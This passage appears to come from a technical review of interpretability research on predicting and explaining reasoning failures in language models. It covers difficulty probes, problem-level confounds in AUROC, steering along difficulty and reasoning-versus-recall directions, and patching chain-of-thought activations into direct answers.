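Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and three proprietary ones, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted 400 puzzles from the original ARC, mostly with low reasoning effort. The models drew the correct output grid for 63–89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21–58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%. Kimi had the lowest accuracy on output grids but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax.

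Part of the drop is expected from chance alone, because a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. Giving it each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it a single test five times exposed one in 20.2%. Varying the test therefore revealed some additional failures, but repetition alone would have exposed most of the total.

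The study also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's examples and test item but then failed another test, its failed answer agreed with the program 21% of the time. That figure is low almost by definition, because a wrong answer cannot agree with a correct program, but it does show that a wrong program did not cause most of these failures.

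This leaves open whether the model had inferred the correct rule when it failed. Each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again from the examples and may have inferred a different one. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. One could check whether the model failed to find the rule or to apply it by showing it its own correct program and repeating the failed test. If it still failed, the problem would be in applying the rule.

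## Difficulty and the need for reasoning: predicting failure before the answer

Only grid puzzles have layouts and selectors, but every question has some degree of difficulty and calls for some mixture of reasoning and recall. Researchers can read both features from a model's activations before it starts to answer, which helps them predict whether it will fail. Predicting a failure is different from explaining or repairing it. If a model fails most olympiad problems, a probe that recognises olympiad problems will predict its failures well, but it will not show what goes wrong or how to prevent it.

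### Hard for people and hard for the model

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of contests for school students. Each problem has a human difficulty rating from 0 to 1, estimated from the results of large numbers of students. To measure difficulty for a model, the researchers had it attempt each problem $K$ times and recorded its success rate:

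$$\hat{s}(q) = \frac{\text{correct attempts at problem } q}{K}$$

$K$ was 50 for two Qwen2.5-Math models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model with low, medium and high effort settings.

The linear probes used the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers trained them on 640 problems and tested them on 2,975 others. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual values. One baseline uses only the length of the problem's text, and the other uses only the words it contains, with more weight on rare words.

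| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
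| Model's success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The wording of a question alone predicts much of how difficult people find it, with a correlation of more than 0.7. Adding the model's activations improves this prediction, and it improves predictions of the model's own success rate by a similar amount.

The two difficulties differ because a human rating depends only on the problem, while a success rate also depends on the model and on how long it reasons. When GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, it solves more of the problems that students find hard, and the correlation between human ratings and the difficulty the probe predicts for the model falls from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The model still writes more on problems that people find hard, even when it solves them reliably. At every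 effort level, the probe predicts the model's failures better than the human ratings do.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the model's chance of success harder to read from its activations. However, the success rate itself may have become harder to predict. Measured over five attempts, it can take only six values, and a model that solves a problem 90% of the time will succeed on all five attempts in 59% of cases. As the model improves, more problems tie at five out of five. The baseline that predicts success from the problem's words also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, and the probe's lead over it was 0.16, 0.19 and 0.15 at the three effort levels. The activations may therefore be as informative as before, relative to the text, about an outcome that now depends more on what happens during the reasoning.

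Predicting a model's failures can be useful even without explaining them. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to whichever of five model settings had the highest predicted chance of success minus a penalty for cost. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less.

### How difficulty can pass for a sign of faulty reasoning

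Other researchers train probes on activations from the model's written reasoning and report that the probes predict, sometimes within a few tokens, whether the answer will be right. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that many such probes may detect only how hard the problem is, rather than whether the reasoning is going wrong.

Studies usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves an easy problem in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard problem in 1 of 10. A probe that detects only which problem the model is working on gives every attempt at the easy problem a 1 and every attempt at the hard problem a 0. The ten right and ten wrong attempts form 100 pairs. The right attempt scores higher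 in 81 of them and ties in 18, so the probe's AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9.

| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Does the right attempt score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | Yes |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | No |

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, which looks excellent. But in the 18 pairs that compare two attempts at the same problem, the probe does no better than a coin toss. In general,

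$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem, here 0.18. If a study collects only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled score contains no direct comparison between a good and a bad attempt at the same problem.

This objection does not undermine the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues, which were meant to measure difficulty. The probes use activations from before the first word of the answer, so their input is the same for every attempt at a problem. They can therefore predict how often a model will fail, but not which attempts will fail.

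### Testing probes with difficulty held fixed

Bulut first measured how well difficulty alone predicts success. In a public collection of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether each solution was right from the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text or activations. Published probes of the model's internal state have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

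Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe using 128 MATH problems with 256 solutions each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller reasoning model. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 that David reported in 2025. Bulut also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough of both. On this comparison, the same probe scored 0.496 and stayed near chance at all ten points tested in the first 512 tokens.

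A further experiment used 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and tested whether measurements of the first 512 tokens, including activations and the model's uncertainty, improved on a prediction of failure based on the problem and the model's identity. On held-out problems, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The experiment therefore found no clear improvement but could have missed a moderate one.

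The activations do contain some information about individual attempts. Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe on what remained. The probe scored 0.556 within problems after 32 tokens, but most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

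Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a stronger signal in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. A probe scored solutions based on their first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only solutions that had not stated an answer by then. In 74% of 73 test pairs, each with a right and a wrong solution to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher.

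Difficulty cannot explain that result, but the information may be in the text as well as in the activations. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens as text did about as well. The comparison was also inconclusive on a second version of the model and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems.

### Does a warning show what went wrong?

Even a probe that correctly predicts a wrong answer may not distinguish a model that could never have solved the problem from one that made a single slip. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. They took wrong solutions to hard maths problems, cut them off at successive points and had the model continue from each point several times. This let them sort the failures by cause:

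- **Beyond the model.** It almost never reached the right answer, even from the beginning.
- **Ruined by one step.** It could still reach the right answer until a particular step, and almost never afterwards.
- **Near miss.** It could still reach the right answer from every point tested.

The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 or 0.78 of a classifier that used features of the text. In the 8B model, the probe was least likely to predict failure when one step had irretrievably ruined the reasoning. It gave 81% of those solutions at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of near misses.

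A second probe, with different training labels and a different design, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order from the same activations. The order therefore depends on how the researchers trained the probe, and treating it as the model's own assessment would be a mistake. No single probe was more accurate at finding the step that ruined the solution than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone. One probe trained specifically to find this step in the 4B model did not beat the rule in any of its ten runs.

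Changing the conditions a model works under can sometimes explain more than a probe. Bulut had the two small models restart the harder problems from scratch with different token limits. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems Ministral solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma's share stayed at 10–12%. Many of Ministral's failures therefore came from running out of tokens. Gemma's failures had some other cause, which the experiment did not identify.

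### Pushing a model along the difficulty direction

If a model uses its representation of difficulty to decide how much to reason, making a problem seem harder should make the model write more. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. The paper defined difficulty as the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B wrote on a problem, and trained probes to predict it from the prompt's activations for 497 olympiad problems. On problems outside the training data, predicted and actual difficulty correlated at 0.77–0.79.

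They then pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations two standard deviations along the difficulty direction at layer 15, on 60 problems. The probes' readings in later layers moved by about 0.19, which on a natural-log scale is a change of roughly a fifth in predicted length, but the actual length of the reasoning did not change.

This is evidence that the direction doesn't control how long the model reasons, but Ishraq and colleagues tried only one layer, one steering strength and one model. They also found that difficulty was spread over 20 to 50 dimensions, so steering along one direction may have left most of the representation unchanged. They point out that Sheng and colleagues found a different direction that does change reasoning length.

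The choice of steering vector may matter too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in several models. The direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered the model, and steering worked better along directions closer to the difference in means. Ishraq and colleagues steered with a probe's direction, so a fairer test of difficulty would also use the difference in means between hard and easy problems, at several layers and strengths. Even if this steering changed the length of the reasoning, researchers would have to show that it corrected wrong answers before calling it a repair.

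Ishraq and colleagues built the probes for a competition to predict whether a model's correct answer would survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradiction. On the competition's 34 labelled cases for small models, answers to easier problems were more robust, and the probe was right 28 times, compared with 24 for a method based on problem length. On the MATH problems, answers to easier problems were less robust, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The probe measured much the same property in both sets, but the labels depended on different changes to the problems. A contradictory premise decided many of the competition labels, and a different kind of rewriting decided most of the MATH labels.

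### One direction for reasoning and recall

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks for a direction that separates questions that require calculation, such as "What is (5 + 2) × 3?", from questions that require recalling a fact, such as "What is the capital of the United States?" The paper tests base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

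Their reasoning questions came from GSM8K and a multilingual version of it. The recall questions came from PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things, and from the humanities part of a Chinese exam benchmark. They also divided MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on many academic subjects, into reasoning and recall questions. GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question needs, from 0 to 1, and they counted questions scoring above 0.5 as reasoning. They then computed a difference-in-means vector at the last token of the question by subtracting the recall mean from the reasoning mean.

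The direction separated the two groups across subjects, question formats and languages. A question's position along it correlated with GPT-4o's score at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary.

Hong and colleagues steered the models by adding the vector on reasoning questions and subtracting it on recall questions. They tuned the steering strength on separate data. The table shows the base models' accuracy, in percent, before and after steering.

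| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro. On GSM8K and PopQA, the gains range from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. The method also requires knowing in advance which kind of question the model will get, because that determines whether to add or subtract the vector.

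The direction of the push does matter. Pushing the models towards recall lowered their accuracy on GSM8K, and lowered it more on GSM-Symbolic, which contains GSM8K problems with changed numbers and other details. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could partly answer from memory. That would explain why a model can solve a familiar problem but fail a variant of it, although the researchers did not check what the training data contained.

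### Does the model treat some questions as the wrong kind?

To explain particular errors, Hong and colleagues looked at MMLU-Pro questions whose activations lay on the opposite side of the divide between reasoning and recall from GPT-4o's label. One question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed $v$. Answering it only requires recalling that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency, but Llama 3 8B's activation lay on the reasoning side, and the model reasoned to the wrong answer, $v/4$. When the researchers pushed the activation towards recall, the model answered $v$.

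The researchers collected 184 such questions that the model had answered wrongly. Steering towards the side that matched the label raised accuracy from 0% to 21%, correcting about 39 answers. They conclude that some errors come from applying the wrong ability rather than from missing knowledge.

The push did correct wrong answers, but that doesn't show that the errors came from activations being on the wrong side. Every answer was initially wrong, so accuracy could only rise. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and with ten, a model that switched to another option at random would be right one time in nine. A useful comparison would be to give the same push to wrong answers whose activations were already on the expected side. If it corrected just as many, being on the wrong side would not be the cause of the errors.

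It is also uncertain how far the direction represents reasoning rather than subject matter. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, studied a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B. When comparing MATH problems with PopQA questions, Nabi could identify the kind of question from prompt length alone 96.5% of the time. In a better-matched set of 400 questions, accuracy was 65% using length, 96% using the words, and 99.75% using the direction. The labels therefore overlap heavily with vocabulary. Hong and colleagues used a variety of subjects and languages, which makes a purely verbal explanation less likely for their direction, but a better test would compare reasoning and recall questions on the same topic with similar wording.

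Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further on maths problems with reinforcement learning. A probe separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly in both versions, but the directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. A vector that steers one version of a model may therefore not work as well on another.

### Moving written reasoning into a direct answer

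Chain of thought often repairs errors, as it did with syllogisms, but it takes many tokens and can still end in a wrong answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) asked whether one activation from the written reasoning is enough to produce the right answer. They gave a model the same GSM8K question twice, once asking it to reason step by step and once asking for only the answer. They then replaced the activation at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the activation of a single token from the reasoning, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

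Without the patch, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the questions right when it answered directly and 84.6% when it reasoned. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one patch led to the right answer, including most of those where the written reasoning had failed. The number of attempts makes this figure less impressive. The reasoning averages about 180 tokens, and the researchers patched about half of the model's 32 layers, so they tried nearly 3,000 patches on a typical question. If each patch worked by luck only 0.2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 99.7% of questions. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked.

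The successful patches often seem to restart the reasoning rather than carry over a finished answer. The patched model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution despite the instruction, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a short answer. Activations from verbs worked more often than those from numbers in a calculation (41.8% versus 13.2%), and activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last. Some of the direct prompt's failures therefore happen because the instruction stops the model from working the problem out.

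In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas extended this to 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and other areas, patching only three late layers. On average, 17% of the activations from the written reasoning gave the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. Without any patch, the models' accuracy was 46% and 52%, so a typical patch does more harm than good.

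Linear probes could distinguish the activations that worked from those that failed, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen on new questions. Question difficulty may inflate these scores. Easy questions probably have more activations that work, so a probe could raise its score just by recognising them. Comparing activations from the same question would remove that advantage.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a separate direction for each question. They averaged the activations that worked ($c^+$) and those that failed ($c^-$), and combined them:

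$$d = c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

Before the model answered, they rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length. The table shows average accuracy across the 25 tasks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average of the failed activations | 9% | 16% |
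| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, the model wrote about 19 tokens on average, compared with 197 for Llama and 245 for Qwen under chain of thought. It also correctly answered 64% to 70% of the questions it had failed both when answering directly and when using chain of thought.

However, Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to every question to decide which activations had worked. When the correct answer is "yes", the activations that work are the ones that make the model say "yes", and their average may simply push it towards that word. This is less likely in arithmetic, where the model wrote out intermediate steps before its answer. To test for this, one could build a direction from activations that lead to a chosen wrong answer and see whether the model gives that answer as reliably as it gave the correct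 one. If it does, the direction selects an answer rather than helping the model solve the question.

The average direction for a task did not help, even on the questions used to compute it. Unlike the task vectors for word relations, these directions depend on the individual question. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but using its predictions left accuracy the same as with no intervention. So far, the method can correct an answer only when someone already knows the right one.
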